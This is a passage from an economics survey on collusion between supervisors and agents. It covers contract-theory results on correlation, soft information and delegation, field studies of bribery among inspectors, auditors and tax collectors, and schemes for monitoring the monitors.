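With these payments, a low-cost builder earns 500 on average whether he is honest or exaggerates, and an honest high-cost builder breaks even. Together, the two builders receive 9,200 more if the wall is built, so they want it built when their joint cost is 8,000 or 9,000 but not when it is 10,000, which is also what the city wants. They gain nothing by colluding, even if they tell each other everything, and the city still gains 1,250.

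This is a case of Laffont and Martimort's general result that the principal can prevent collusion at no cost when the agents' private information is independent. They compare preventing collusion this way to selling the whole arrangement to the third party, who then wants what the principal wants.

The result requires a contract that can pay the two agents different amounts. Their 1997 paper also covers anonymous contracts, which must pay both agents the same. Laffont's survey justifies this restriction by assuming that the agents have agreed to split all payments equally. In the example, the city would then have to pay each builder 4,500 for a wall and 500 for no wall to keep the same averages. A pair with one low and one high cost would earn nothing by building and 1,000 by both claiming high costs, so collusion would cost the city something after all.

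### Why correlation matters

Now suppose the builders' costs are the same in 60% of cases, perhaps because they buy from the same quarry. Each builder's report is then evidence about the other's cost. The city can pay 4,000 to a builder who claims low costs. It can pay 7,000 to a builder who claims high costs if the other does too, and 2,000 if the other claims low costs.

An honest high-cost builder receives 5,000 on average and breaks even. A low-cost builder who claimed high costs would receive 7,000 only 40% of the time and would average 4,000, no more than he gets by being honest. The city can therefore build every wall, pay no more than the true cost on average, and gain 2,000.

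Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that a principal can do this with any correlation, however small, although the bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the builders' costs matched in only 51% of cases, the city would have to pay each builder 29,500 when both claimed high costs and charge a builder 20,500 if only he did.

These bets fail when the agents collude. At 60%, two low-cost builders who both claim high costs receive 14,000 instead of 8,000. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in the journal version of *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that the principal then has to accept less than the efficient outcome. To keep the pair honest, she has to set their total pay so that they want what she wants, but she can't do that while also using bets to take away each agent's information rent, because those bets make total pay depend heavily on the agents' reports. When the agents'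 information is independent, she loses nothing by giving up the bets, since they wouldn't reduce the rents.

In the example, the city goes back to cancelling the wall when both builders claim high costs. If it offers both builders the same terms, its average gain is as follows.

| Builders' costs | If they act separately | If they can collude |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| The same in 60% of cases | 2,000 | 1,160 |

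Allowing for collusion thus removes what Laffont called a paradox. Without collusion, the theory implied that a principal can exploit agents most easily when they know each other best, and that even a trace of correlation raises her gain from 1,250 to 2,000. If the agents can collude, a slight correlation changes her gain only slightly.

Laffont and Martimort found that when the colluders' private information is weakly correlated, the principal has to satisfy the same constraints on joint lies as if the two had told each other everything. Their secrets matter when the correlation is nearly perfect, because the principal can then come close to the efficient outcome by cancelling production when their reports differ. This rarely affects honest agents, but it breaks up the collusive agreement. If the colluders could prove their information to each other, she would instead have to accept large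 inefficiencies.

These results come from a model with two agents, each of whom has one of two possible secrets. The agents want a public good and have to pay towards it, although the argument also applies to builders. In larger groups, some members may also collude against the others, which the method does not address.

### Claims without proof

Laffont and Martimort's agents can only make claims about themselves, without evidence. A supervisor may also have only soft information, which cannot be verified. Tirole had held that collusion makes soft information useless, but Baliga showed that it can be worth as much to the principal as hard, or verifiable, information. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* (Chiou, 2017) explains why and shows where Baliga's result fails.

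In Baliga's model, the agent knows what the supervisor has found, and the principal prevents collusion by rewarding the supervisor for reporting low costs. For example, a builder's cost may be 4,000 or 5,000, and a surveyor either learns that it is low or learns nothing. If a bribe loses 40% of its value, the reward has to be 600, which is what the surveyor would keep from a bribe of 1,000. But if the surveyor doesn't need proof, he could also claim the reward after learning nothing.

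The city can prevent this by also asking the builder to report, at the same time as the surveyor. If the surveyor claims that costs are low, the price falls to 4,000, but he gets his reward only if the builder confirms that the surveyor knew this and then does the work. When the surveyor does know, the builder gains nothing by denying that he knows, because the price is 4,000 either way. The builder has no reason to confirm a false claim, and the surveyor's reward of 600 is too small to compensate him for the 1,000 fall in price.

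This simple version assumes the builder answers honestly when he gains nothing either way. But it shows why the city does not have to pay more for soft information than for proof. Soft information allows one extra lie, the false claim that costs are low, and this lie hurts the builder.

Chiou shows that the equivalence fails when the extra lie helps the agent. Suppose the wall is worth 6,000 and only 30% of builders have high costs. Without a surveyor, the city does best to offer 4,000 and go without a wall if the builder refuses, which gives it 1,400 on average. A surveyor who identifies 60% of the high-cost builders would let the city offer them 5,000, which raises that average by 180.

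If the surveyor must prove his claims, the city gets this 180 without paying a reward, because the builder wants the proof reported and the surveyor can't forge it. If no proof is needed, a low-cost builder will pay the surveyor up to 1,000 to say falsely that the builder's costs are high. To prevent this when bribes lose 40% of their value, the city would have to pay the surveyor 600 every time a builder worked for 4,000. That would cost 420 per project on average, so the city would be better off without the surveyor. Hiring him is worthwhile only if bribes lose at least about three quarters of their value.

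Chiou also considers two changes to Baliga's model:

- A low-cost builder may have better offers elsewhere. If he can earn 1,500 on another job, he won't build the wall for less than 5,500, while a high-cost builder would do it for 5,000. The high-cost builder now wants to pass as a low-cost one, so the false claim that Baliga's city could ignore becomes worth buying, and soft information is again worth less than proof.
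- The supervisor may care about his next job. Future employers prefer a surveyor who discovers things. If his discoveries lower the builder's price, his ambition makes him harder to bribe, and soft information remains worth as much as proof. If they raise the price, soft information is worth less than proof even without ambition, and ambition makes collusion worse because both of them now want a false discovery. Chiou finds that the principal may respond by giving future employers less information about the supervisor's performance, for example in a reference letter.

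Because of these exceptions, Baliga's result is a poor reason to ignore the difference between evidence and opinion. Before ignoring it, a principal has to work out which false reports the agent would pay the supervisor to make.

### A supervisor who is not sure

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found another way soft information keeps its value. In their model, bribes lose no value when they change hands, but the supervisor has only a possibly mistaken impression of the agent's cost. The agent knows both his own cost and the supervisor's impression.

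Suppose the wall is again worth 6,000, half of builders have low costs, and the surveyor's impression is right 80% of the time. If the city knew his impression, it would offer 4,000 to a builder who seemed cheap and 5,000 to one who seemed expensive, gaining 1,300 on average instead of the 1,000 it would gain without the surveyor. But if the surveyor is on a fixed wage, he can sell a false report to a low-cost builder who seems cheap.

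The city can add a bet to the surveyor's wage. If he reports that the builder seems cheap, he gains 1,000 when the builder accepts 4,000 and loses 4,000 when the builder refuses. If he reports that the builder seems expensive, his pay does not change. When the builder does seem cheap to him, the bet is worth nothing on average, because he has an 80% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000.

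He would like to keep the bet for low-cost builders and report the others as expensive. But he would have to ask builders their costs, and a low-cost builder would claim high costs to get 5,000. To get the truth, he would have to pay every low-cost builder 1,000. That would cost him 800 on average, exactly what he would save by avoiding the losses. He therefore gains nothing from collusion, and the city gets the full 1,300.

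If the surveyor knew the builder's cost, he could keep the 1,000 and still avoid the loss of 4,000, so he would gain an average of 800 by colluding. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues confirm that in their model, as Tirole had said, soft information is useless if the colluders share all their knowledge. Soft information is useful in the model because the supervisor is unsure of the agent's cost.

A more accurate supervisor can therefore be worth less. The loss in the bet rises from 4,000 to 19,000 if the surveyor is right 95% of the time, and to 99,000 if he is right 99% of the time. The larger loss doesn't matter if he is indifferent to risk and can always pay it, but a surveyor who dislikes risk has to be compensated for taking the bet. If he is always right, he and the builder act like a single person who knows the cost. In the model, a risk-averse supervisor is most useful when his accuracy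 is somewhere between 50% and 100%.

The principal can also make the bet smaller by changing how much she orders from the agent. In the model, she normally orders less from a high-cost agent who seemed low-cost than from one who seemed high-cost. The stake is the difference between these two amounts multiplied by the difference in unit cost. The more the supervisor dislikes risk, the closer together she sets the two amounts. His information always has some value, but that value approaches zero as his dislike of risk grows without limit.

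### Hiring through the supervisor

A principal who employs a supervisor can deal with both the supervisor and the agent herself, or let the supervisor hire the agent. Mookherjee explains that dealing with both directly is never worse if nobody colludes, communication is free, and the principal can commit to a full contract, because she can always copy whatever the supervisor would have decided. Delegation may also reduce her control, because the supervisor uses his authority for his own ends.

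Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that, in their model, collusion removes this advantage of direct contracting. The city could deal only with the surveyor, paying him 5,000 for a finished wall and charging him 3,900 if there is none. He would then choose what to offer the builder.

If the builder seems cheap, the surveyor offers 4,000. He has an 80% chance of keeping 1,000 and a 20% chance of losing 3,900, so he gains 20 on average. If the builder seems expensive, an offer of 4,000 would lose him 2,920 on average, so he offers 5,000 and breaks even. The city gains 1,290, which is 10 less than with the best direct contract. The city can make this difference as small as it likes by raising the charge closer to 4,000.

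The principal would not benefit from using direct contact with the agent to guarantee him more if he refuses a side deal. The supervisor misses profitable deals because he tries to get as much as possible out of the agent, and a better guarantee leaves him less to get. The principal therefore wants the agent's guarantee to be as low as possible, and a supervisor who hires the agent will keep it low for his own benefit.

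Delegation even has an advantage over a direct contract. When an agent refuses a side deal under a direct contract, the supervisor may change his mind about the agent's cost, which can lead to outcomes the principal did not intend. Delegation avoids this problem because an agent who refuses the supervisor's offer gets nothing, whatever the supervisor thinks. However, the principal must be able to commit to not talking to the agent.

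The equivalence also depends on other conditions. The surveyor must pay 3,900 if a wall is missing. If limited liability ruled this out, he would offer the builder 4,000 whatever his impression and hope to keep 1,000. Half the walls would go unbuilt, and the city would gain only 500, half of what it could get by hiring the builder directly at a fixed price of 5,000. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues note that direct contracting is also better if secret agreements are hard to enforce or if many supervisors are honest. Delegation becomes more expensive if the agent can bargain effectively over his pay with the supervisor.

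### Three possible costs

Celik reached a different conclusion in work first circulated in 2001 and published in 2009. According to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, who discuss the 2001 version, he found that a principal can do strictly better by contracting with both the supervisor and the agent than by delegating to the supervisor.

The models differ mainly in what the supervisor observes. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, there are two possible costs, and the supervisor can never rule out either. In Celik's model, the supervisor learns for certain which group of possible costs the agent's cost belongs to, but not which cost in that group it is. For example, if costs can be 4,000, 5,000 or 6,000, a surveyor might learn that the builder's cost is not 6,000 but be unable to tell whether it is 4,000 or 5,000.

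This matters, probably because the argument for delegation depends on there being only two possible costs. The principal then has to worry only about a low-cost agent pretending to have high costs, and lowering the agent's guarantee always makes collusion harder. With three possible costs, she may want to raise the guarantee for some agents and not for others, which she can do only if she deals with them directly.

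The two models also differ in that Celik did not let the colluders leave part of their agreement to chance, while Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did. In 2003 they called it an open question whether their equivalence would hold with more than two costs if everything else in their model stayed the same.

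## Tests with real inspectors, auditors and tax collectors, 2003 to 2019

Most of the early evidence on collusion came from sociologists' accounts of factories and offices, and it usually fitted several explanations equally well. From 2003, economists published studies that measured how real supervisors responded to changes in their pay, their risk of detection or the way they were hired.

### Hospital buyers in Buenos Aires

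A hospital's purchasing officer can agree to overpay a supplier and share the difference. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, looked for signs of such deals in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, where the city cracked down on corruption in 1996 and 1997. They tracked the prices of basic supplies that hardly differ between sellers, so better quality cannot explain a high price.

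The prices hospitals paid for supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown. They then rose again, but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

The study also tests the claim that well-paid officials are more honest. When auditing was most intense, higher wages made no difference to the prices hospitals paid. When auditing eased to an intermediate level, hospitals with better-paid officers paid less. Becker and Stigler's wage formula implies roughly this pattern, because almost any wage deters bribery when detection is nearly certain, but a higher wage is needed as detection becomes less likely.

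Nobody assigned the wages or the audits at random, so the hospitals with well-paid officers may have differed in other ways. Prices are also an indirect measure of bribery, because an officer who starts comparing suppliers when auditors are watching will get a better price even if he never took a bribe.

### Police pay on the road to Ouagadougou

In July 2010, Ghana doubled the pay of its police, partly to reduce the small bribes that officers collect at roadside checkpoints. The police had historically been the country's worst-paid public workers. Customs officers, who also stop trucks and take bribes, got no such rise.

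*Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, by Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, uses this difference to test the wage remedy. Its data come from truck drivers who travelled the nearly 1,000 kilometres by road between the port of Tema in Ghana and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. For a project of the American aid agency USAID, the drivers recorded who stopped them, how long each stop took and what they paid. They paid an average of 27 bribes per trip. The study covers 2,147 trucks and about 47,000 stops between 2006 and 2012, almost 35,000 of them in Ghana.

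The main test compares the change in the bribes police took after July 2010 with the change in the bribes customs officers took. Anything that affected all bribes on the road, such as a busier port, should have affected both groups, so the comparison removes its effect.

Compared with customs officers, the police spent 1.6 minutes (19%) longer on each stop trying to get a bribe. They also took about 120 CFA francs (roughly 25 US cents) more per stop, when the average bribe was just under a dollar. They let 19% of trucks go without paying, up from 10% before the pay rise, but they stopped each truck more often, so the number of bribes a driver paid per trip did not change. When Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang added stops in Burkina Faso and compared payments by the same truck on both sides of the border, the increase in the bribe was about a third.

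The wage formula does not predict that higher pay will increase bribes. Ghana raised pay without strengthening enforcement, so no change in bribes would have been easy to explain.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that officers compare their income with what they think a person of their standing should earn, and that the pay rise increased this target by more than it increased their pay. They credit the idea to Kofi, an Accra taxi driver, who told them that the rise had made policemen more important and that they then needed the income of important people. They also considered pressure from relatives who expect more from a well-paid officer, and the hope of promotion in a force that may value officers who bring in bribes. They thought both explanations less likely but could not rule them out with their data.

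The size of the increase in police bribes is less certain than the failure of higher pay to reduce them. Police bribes were already rising relative to customs bribes from 2008, although not in the year just before the reform. Part of the later gap also arose because customs officers took less in bribes. Rerunning the analysis as if the pay rise had happened a year earlier showed no effect, which is reassuring. Even if the older trend explains the whole increase, doubling police pay did not reduce bribes.

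The project recorded only trucks whose papers were in order, about a third of the long-distance traffic. These drivers had no offence to hide, so most of what they paid was closer to extortion than to a price for silence. The study therefore provides little evidence on how a pay rise affects the bribes that drivers with illegal cargo pay to keep officials quiet.

Officers' pay is only one influence on what a checkpoint can charge. In *Competition and corruption*, Foltz and Li (2023) studied West African trucking on two alternative corridors and found that market structure matters too. A driver who can take another road can avoid officers who ask for too much.

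Other research on public pay is also inconclusive. *Money matters* describes the link between low pay and corruption as surprisingly weak, and *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, calls the evidence on pay rises mixed. *Money matters* lists a 2001 comparison of countries by Van Rijckeghem and Weder among studies that found weak correlations or none, while the World Bank paper lists it among those that found less corruption where wages were higher. The findings probably conflict partly because governments that raise pay differ in how hard they look for bribes.

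### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator is the principal, the plant is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

A plant and an auditor in this position can collude without any hidden payment. The fee is legal and the regulator knows about it, but the regulator cannot see an understanding that the plant will hire someone else next year if the readings are too high. If an auditor makes a profit of 200 a year from a client and expects to keep a satisfied one for five years, an honest report of high pollution would cost him 1,000. The plant gets his silence for a fee that it has to pay some auditor anyway, and if he refuses, a competitor may accept.

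Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the regulator and the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor drop a strict one.
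- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, which took the auditor's income out of the plant's hands.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. These back-checks gave the regulator something to compare with the auditor's figures.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The experiment showed that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Dalton's factory chemists had also written down ideal results, but in Gujarat the researchers could measure how far the reports were from the truth and see who gained.

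Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average across pollutants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary between plants.) The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. The experiment didn't change the legal limits or the penalties, so plants most likely responded because they expected the regulator to see their true emissions. An honest supervisor influences an agent in the same way in the models.

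Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so comparing the new system with the old shows only the combined effect of the changes. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began only in the second year, and one can compare reports from before and after. But this comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because by then the auditors had also had time to learn that the back-checks were real.

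In theory, each change probably depends on the others to work. Random assignment and central payment stop a plant from rewarding an auditor with future business, but an auditor on a fixed fee would lose nothing by accepting cash, or by inventing a reading to save himself the work. Back-checks discourage this only if the result has consequences for the auditor. Accuracy pay without random assignment might also fail, because the plant could still offer years of repeat business in exchange for one false report. An experiment that gave different plants different parts of the package could test these guesses.

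Like Kofman and Lawarrée's external auditor, the technicians who did the back-checks had to be honest for the scheme to work. They apparently were over the two years, with researchers involved. If the scheme ran for decades, plants and auditors would have more time to find out who the technicians were and what bribes they would accept.

More inspections reduced pollution less than better reports did. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described a second experiment with the same regulator, in which randomly chosen plants received many more official inspections. Average pollution hardly fell. They argue that inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

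### Bonuses for tax collectors in Punjab

Becker and Stigler's idea of letting enforcers keep the fines resembles tax farming, in which states from the Roman empire to the French monarchy sold the right to collect taxes to "tax farmers", who kept some or all of the money. Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux* (2016), tested a milder version with the government of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province.

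Punjab calculates its urban property tax by formula, so every building has a correct tax bill, but the government relies on inspectors for the facts that go into the formula. Rented homes are taxed ten times as much as homes where the owner lives, and commercial buildings three to six times as much as residential ones. An inspector can save an owner a large sum by recording a tenant as the owner or leaving a building off the register.

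The study's model shows why a bonus should affect owners differently. Suppose two owners each owe 1,000, and the inspector can reduce the bill to nothing. For the inspector, the risk or bad conscience of evasion is equivalent to losing 200. Evasion is equivalent to losing 300 for the first owner and 600 for the second, perhaps because officials could seal the second owner's shop. If the inspector and each owner split the gain equally, the results are as follows.

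| | Owner who finds evasion cheap | Owner who finds evasion costly |
|---|---|---|
| Most the owner would pay | 700 | 400 |
| Least the inspector accepts without a bonus | 200 | 200 |
| Result without a bonus | Bribe of 450 | Bribe of 300 |
| Least the inspector accepts with a bonus of 30% of the tax | 500 | 500 |
| Result with the bonus | Bribe of 600 | No deal, tax of 1,000 |

The government collects more tax only from owners whose deals with the inspector were barely worthwhile to begin with. The others keep evading tax and pay the inspector more.

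The experiment covered all 482 of the province's tax areas, which officials call circles. Each has a team of an inspector, a clerk and a constable. Public lotteries placed 218 circles in one of three bonus schemes over two years. In two of the schemes, the team received 20% to 40% of what it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many staff at least doubled their pay.

| Scheme | What the bonus depended on | Revenue after two years, compared with other circles | Government's return on the bonuses |
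|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Revenue alone | 14% higher | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue plus | Revenue, taxpayer satisfaction and accurate assessments | 10% higher | 14% to 28% |
| Flexible bonus | A committee's ranking of the circle on several measures | 6% higher, which could be chance | −14% to 0% |

Over the two years, revenue grew by 41% in the bonus circles and 28% in the others. Taxpayers in the bonus circles were about as satisfied with the tax office as taxpayers elsewhere. This is not strong evidence that they were treated well, since an owner may be satisfied after paying a bribe that reduces the tax.

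Khan and colleagues also surveyed more than 16,000 properties. Few people in a pilot survey would say whether they had paid a bribe, so the interviewers asked how much the owner of a similar property would usually pay in bribes. In bonus circles, the answer was 594 rupees (about $6) higher, an increase of roughly a third. The estimate is imprecise and based on hearsay, but owners in these circles also said people had to pay bribes more often. Their reported tax payments were essentially the same as elsewhere.

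The additional revenue came from a small number of properties. Bonus circles had on average 83 more properties with a new or changed valuation than circles without bonuses. Of these, 74 were new to the register, about 3% of the taxable properties in a circle. More than half of the newly registered buildings were built before 2011, and a third were built at least five years before the experiment. The inspectors had probably known about them and started to report them once they could earn a bonus for it.

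Owners whose valuations changed paid far more tax but did not report higher bribes, while other owners did. Their new valuations were about right, whereas official values in general were about 19% below the survey's estimates. Inspectors concentrated on valuable and commercial properties. There is some evidence that owners with friends or relatives in politics lost the protection they had elsewhere. But the study makes many comparisons, and one could easily look meaningful by chance.

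These results closely match the model, including its less welcome prediction that bribes would grow. Polinsky and Shavell counted larger bribes as an advantage because they discourage the offence, but that benefit is harder to see with a property tax. People don't stop owning houses because inspectors demand larger bribes, so most of the increase is a transfer from owners to inspectors.

The experiment also separates the effect of a bonus from the effect of a higher income. In the second year, the three schemes paid inspectors similar average amounts, about 256,000 to 282,000 rupees each, but the revenue scheme raised more than twice as much tax as the flexible bonus. If higher income alone had made inspectors honest, the schemes should have raised similar amounts. Another group of circles received the same reports and meetings as the revenue scheme without the money, and their revenue did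 not clearly rise. The extra pay seems to have worked mainly because it depended on each additional rupee collected.

Paying for accuracy was less successful than in Gujarat. Assessments under the revenue plus scheme did not become more accurate, and may have become slightly less so. One likely reason is that the survey covered only about 25 ordinary properties in a circle of several thousand and then ranked the circle against others, so an inspector who corrected a single valuation could expect almost no effect on his bonus. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checks repeated the auditor's own measurements.

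Khan and colleagues recommend short-term bonuses, for example during a general revaluation, together with audits and penalties for bribery. Properties stay on the register after the bonus ends, so a temporary scheme could keep producing revenue. Their estimates of the return include only the government's money, and two years may be too short for resentment of the higher bribes to build up.

### Better postings as a prize

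Civil service rules often prevent a government from paying bonuses, but most governments can still decide where their staff work. In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) tested postings as a reward with 525 inspectors in the same tax department over two years.

They divided the inspectors' circles into groups of about ten. In a random half of the groups, inspectors learned at the start of the year that they would choose among their group's circles at the end of the year, in order of how much each had improved his circle's tax performance, largest improvement first. An inspector gains nothing by hiding which circles he prefers, because he gets the best one still available when his turn comes.

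Revenue was about 5% higher than in the other groups in the first year and 9% higher in the second. The bonus schemes had raised revenue by about as much, but the postings scheme required no extra pay. In the first year, the gain came before anyone had moved, so the experiment shows that a desirable post can work as a reward. It does not test Tirole's argument that moving supervisors breaks up their side deals.

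The reward does not motivate all inspectors equally. An inspector whose favourite circle nobody else wants will get it even if he does little, and one who expects to come last regardless of effort has little reason to try. Khan and colleagues asked inspectors for their preferences beforehand, calculated who had most to gain from working harder, and found that those inspectors increased revenue more.

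Using the scheme two years in a row had no larger effect than using it once, and perhaps a smaller one. Inspectors may have learned where they were likely to rank, or disliked having to defend a post they had just won. Khan and colleagues suggest using such schemes only occasionally.

High performers tended to choose larger circles, which suits a government that wants its best inspectors where most of the tax is due. But inspectors can also collect more bribes in a large circle. Khan and colleagues point out that the prospect of rents from a future posting can motivate inspectors to perform well now. If some of those rents are bribes, taxpayers in the popular circles pay part of the inspectors' reward.

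### Making it legal to pay

All these studies changed what supervisors could gain or lose. In 2011, Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser at India's finance ministry, proposed changing the legal position of the person who pays the bribe. His paper, *Why, for a Class of Bribes*, argues for making it legal to pay "harassment bribes", his term for payments that officials demand for something a person is already entitled to, such as a passport or a tax refund.

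Indian law punished both the giver and the taker of a bribe. Basu argued that this gave both of them a reason to keep quiet once the bribe was paid. He proposed that the giver should go free and get the bribe back if a court convicted the official, and that the official's punishment should roughly double. The giver would then have a reason to complain, and an official who expected a complaint would not ask for a bribe.

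Suppose an official demands a bribe of 300 for a passport, and the law would fine both the official and the applicant 600. If the applicant complained, she would lose 600 as well as the bribe, so she says nothing. Under Basu's rule, she would get her 300 back and the official would pay 1,200. If half of all complaints led to a conviction and complaining cost her 50 in time and fares, she could expect to gain 100. But if only one complaint in ten succeeded, her expected refund would be 30, less than the 50 she would spend, so she would not complain.

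The last figure points to a practical objection, because a slow or corrupt court system leaves little reason to complain. There are others:

- People who now refuse to pay, out of conscience or fear of the law, may start paying once it is legal.
- An applicant who was never asked for a bribe could threaten to accuse the official of taking one. Unless the applicant needs proof, the rule creates the same danger of false reports as a reward for soft information.
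- Officials can retaliate against people who complain, for example by delaying their next application.
- The boundary is unclear. An applicant whose papers are nearly in order may be paying for a service she is owed, for an exception, or for both.

In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues tested the proposal to give immunity to citizens who pay bribes, using a laboratory experiment in which participants played citizens and officials for money. They found that immunity could considerably reduce demands for bribes. The effect was weaker when citizens had little to gain financially from complaining or when officials could retaliate.

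A laboratory game leaves out the courts, the waiting and the fear of a real official, so it cannot show how much bribery the rule would prevent in India. The finding on retaliation probably applies best outside the laboratory, because it depends on repeated dealings, which also hold side deals together in Tirole's account. A restaurant owner who sees the same health inspector every few months has more reason to fear retaliation than someone who needs a passport once in ten years.

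Basu did not intend the rule for bribes that buy something illegal. A factory that pays an inspector to overlook a violation has got what it wanted, and a complaint would expose the violation as well as the bribe. Immunity would mainly make bribery safer for the factory.

India adopted only a narrow form of the idea when it changed its law in 2018. Giving a bribe remains a crime, except for people who were compelled to pay and who report it within seven days. Anyone who waits longer can be prosecuted, as under the old law, and so has as much reason as the official to keep quiet.

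## Rules that make colluders distrust each other, 1992 to 2026

Kofman and Lawarrée's external auditor kept an internal auditor honest, and technicians did the same for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but both schemes needed someone the principal could trust. Without such a person, anyone who catches a corrupt supervisor can take a bribe too, and so can whoever catches them. Economists have looked for ways out of this regress, and several of their schemes give one of the colluders a secret or a reason to betray the other.

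### A bribe to hide a bribe

*Notes on Bribery and the Control of Corruption* (Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, 1992) models a chain of officials in which someone caught taking a bribe can bribe the official who caught him.

A made-up case shows how such a chain weakens a penalty. Suppose officials who take bribes have a 20% chance of getting caught, and the fine is twice the bribe. If the people who catch them are honest, an inspector who takes a bribe of 1,000 loses 400 on average. If he can bribe whoever catches him and the two split the gain equally, he pays about 1,130 instead of the 2,000 fine, and his average loss falls to about 225. He pays slightly more than half the fine because the official who takes his bribe might get caught as well.

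A fine of five times the bribe would stop bribery throughout the chain, since an official would then expect to lose everything he took. But the fines would have to grow fivefold with each official. The inspector who took 1,000 would face a fine of 5,000 and would pay up to that much to escape it. An official who accepted 5,000 would have to face a fine of 25,000, and the next a fine of 125,000, which few officials could pay.

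### Planted offences

Even an incorruptible monitor may have no reason to check. If ticket inspections deter every fare dodger, the inspector finds nobody whether he checks tickets or not, so the train company cannot tell whether he did his job.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed that the principal sometimes secretly tell the agent to misbehave. Because she arranged the offence, she knows what a diligent monitor would have found. For example, a company could send an employee to travel without a ticket one day in twenty. If the inspector values the effort of careful checking at 20 a day, a reward of 400 for reporting that employee is enough, because it averages 20 a day.

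Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, thinks the approach suits repeated tasks such as airport security, where staged violations do little harm. He adds that the principal must keep her word and not collude with the agent. Otherwise the company and its employee could deny having staged anything and keep the 400.

The monitor and the agent can cheat as well. For half the reward, the employee could tell the inspector where he will sit, and the inspector could then ignore every other passenger. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) point out this weakness in *Sweet Lemons* and argue that their own scheme, which uses secret contracts, can fix it.

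### Rewards that have to keep growing

Leonid Hurwicz suggested avoiding an endless regress of monitors by arranging them in a circle, in which B monitors A, C checks B's monitoring, and A checks C's. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that this would work, because each monitor has some control over the person who checks him. He instead studies an endless chain of new monitors.

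Each monitor can investigate the previous person at a cost. Whether or not he investigates, he then accuses that person or reports nothing. If he reports nothing, the process ends. If he makes an accusation, he earns a reward, and another monitor checks whether he had any basis for it. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can take a bribe from the person he caught to stay silent.

Two conditions have to hold at every step:

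- The reward for exposing someone must at least equal that person's punishment. Otherwise both of them gain if the monitor takes a bribe.
- The reward must not exceed the expected punishment for inventing an accusation. Otherwise the monitor accuses everyone without looking.

Suppose a monitor who invents an accusation has an 80% chance of being punished. If an accusation earns a reward of 1,000, the punishment for inventing one must be 1,250. The next monitor must then receive at least 1,250 for exposing a false accusation, so the punishment for a false claim at that step must be about 1,560. At this rate, the 32nd monitor would need a reward of more than a million.

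Strulovici proves that if checks are imperfect and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor investigates and reports truthfully in an equilibrium without bribes. Once one monitor's report is unrelated to the truth, the monitor before him has no reason to be truthful either, and so on back to the first monitor.

The theorem is probably most worrying for long chains with weak checks. In the main model, a monitor who reports nothing faces no investigation, but Strulovici also sketches a version in which he does face one. In that version, punishments have to grow without limit if the chance of detecting an invented accusation and the chance of detecting shirking or concealment add up to less than one. If both chances are above one half, that argument no longer applies. The chain also has only one monitor at each step, and Strulovici notes that having several might make collusion harder, as Kofman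 and Lawarrée's pair of auditors did.

### Evidence that runs out

Strulovici (2020) leaves bribes aside and studies whether self-interested investigators can establish a fact when they report one after another. His main example is a doping test with two blood samples, A and B. The laboratory that tests sample B has the only remaining evidence, so nobody can contradict it and it can report whatever suits it. The laboratory that tests sample A knows that the report on B will not depend on the athlete's blood, so comparing the two reports cannot give that laboratory a reason to report honestly.

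Honest reports are impossible whenever the number of samples has a known upper limit, however large the rewards and punishments. Even with a thousand samples, some laboratory would eventually hold the last one, and the incentives for honesty would fail there and then at each earlier laboratory, back to the first. Strulovici calls the shrinking supply of evidence "information attrition".

Rewards can work when investigators can always gather more evidence, as when they reread a mathematical proof or weigh another electron. An investigator receives a reward if the final verdict agrees with his report and a punishment if it doesn't, and the amounts depend on how surprising the report was. If earlier findings strongly suggest that a claim is true, someone who reports that it is false risks only a mild punishment and could earn a large reward. Investigators keep working until the evidence points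 clearly enough one way. Large enough rewards and punishments can bring the verdict as close to certainty as the principal likes.

The regress can also stop at someone others believe to be honest. If everyone thought the laboratory with sample B told the truth, comparing the two laboratories' reports could keep the laboratory with sample A honest. Even a small chance of honesty can be enough, but the rewards and punishments have to grow as that chance shrinks. At a 10% chance, they would have to be roughly ten times larger than if honesty were certain.

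Another possibility is to test both samples at the same time and reward laboratories whose results match. Strulovici objects that whoever collects the results may want a particular verdict and can tell the laboratories what to report. The laboratories could also settle on the same answer without testing anything.

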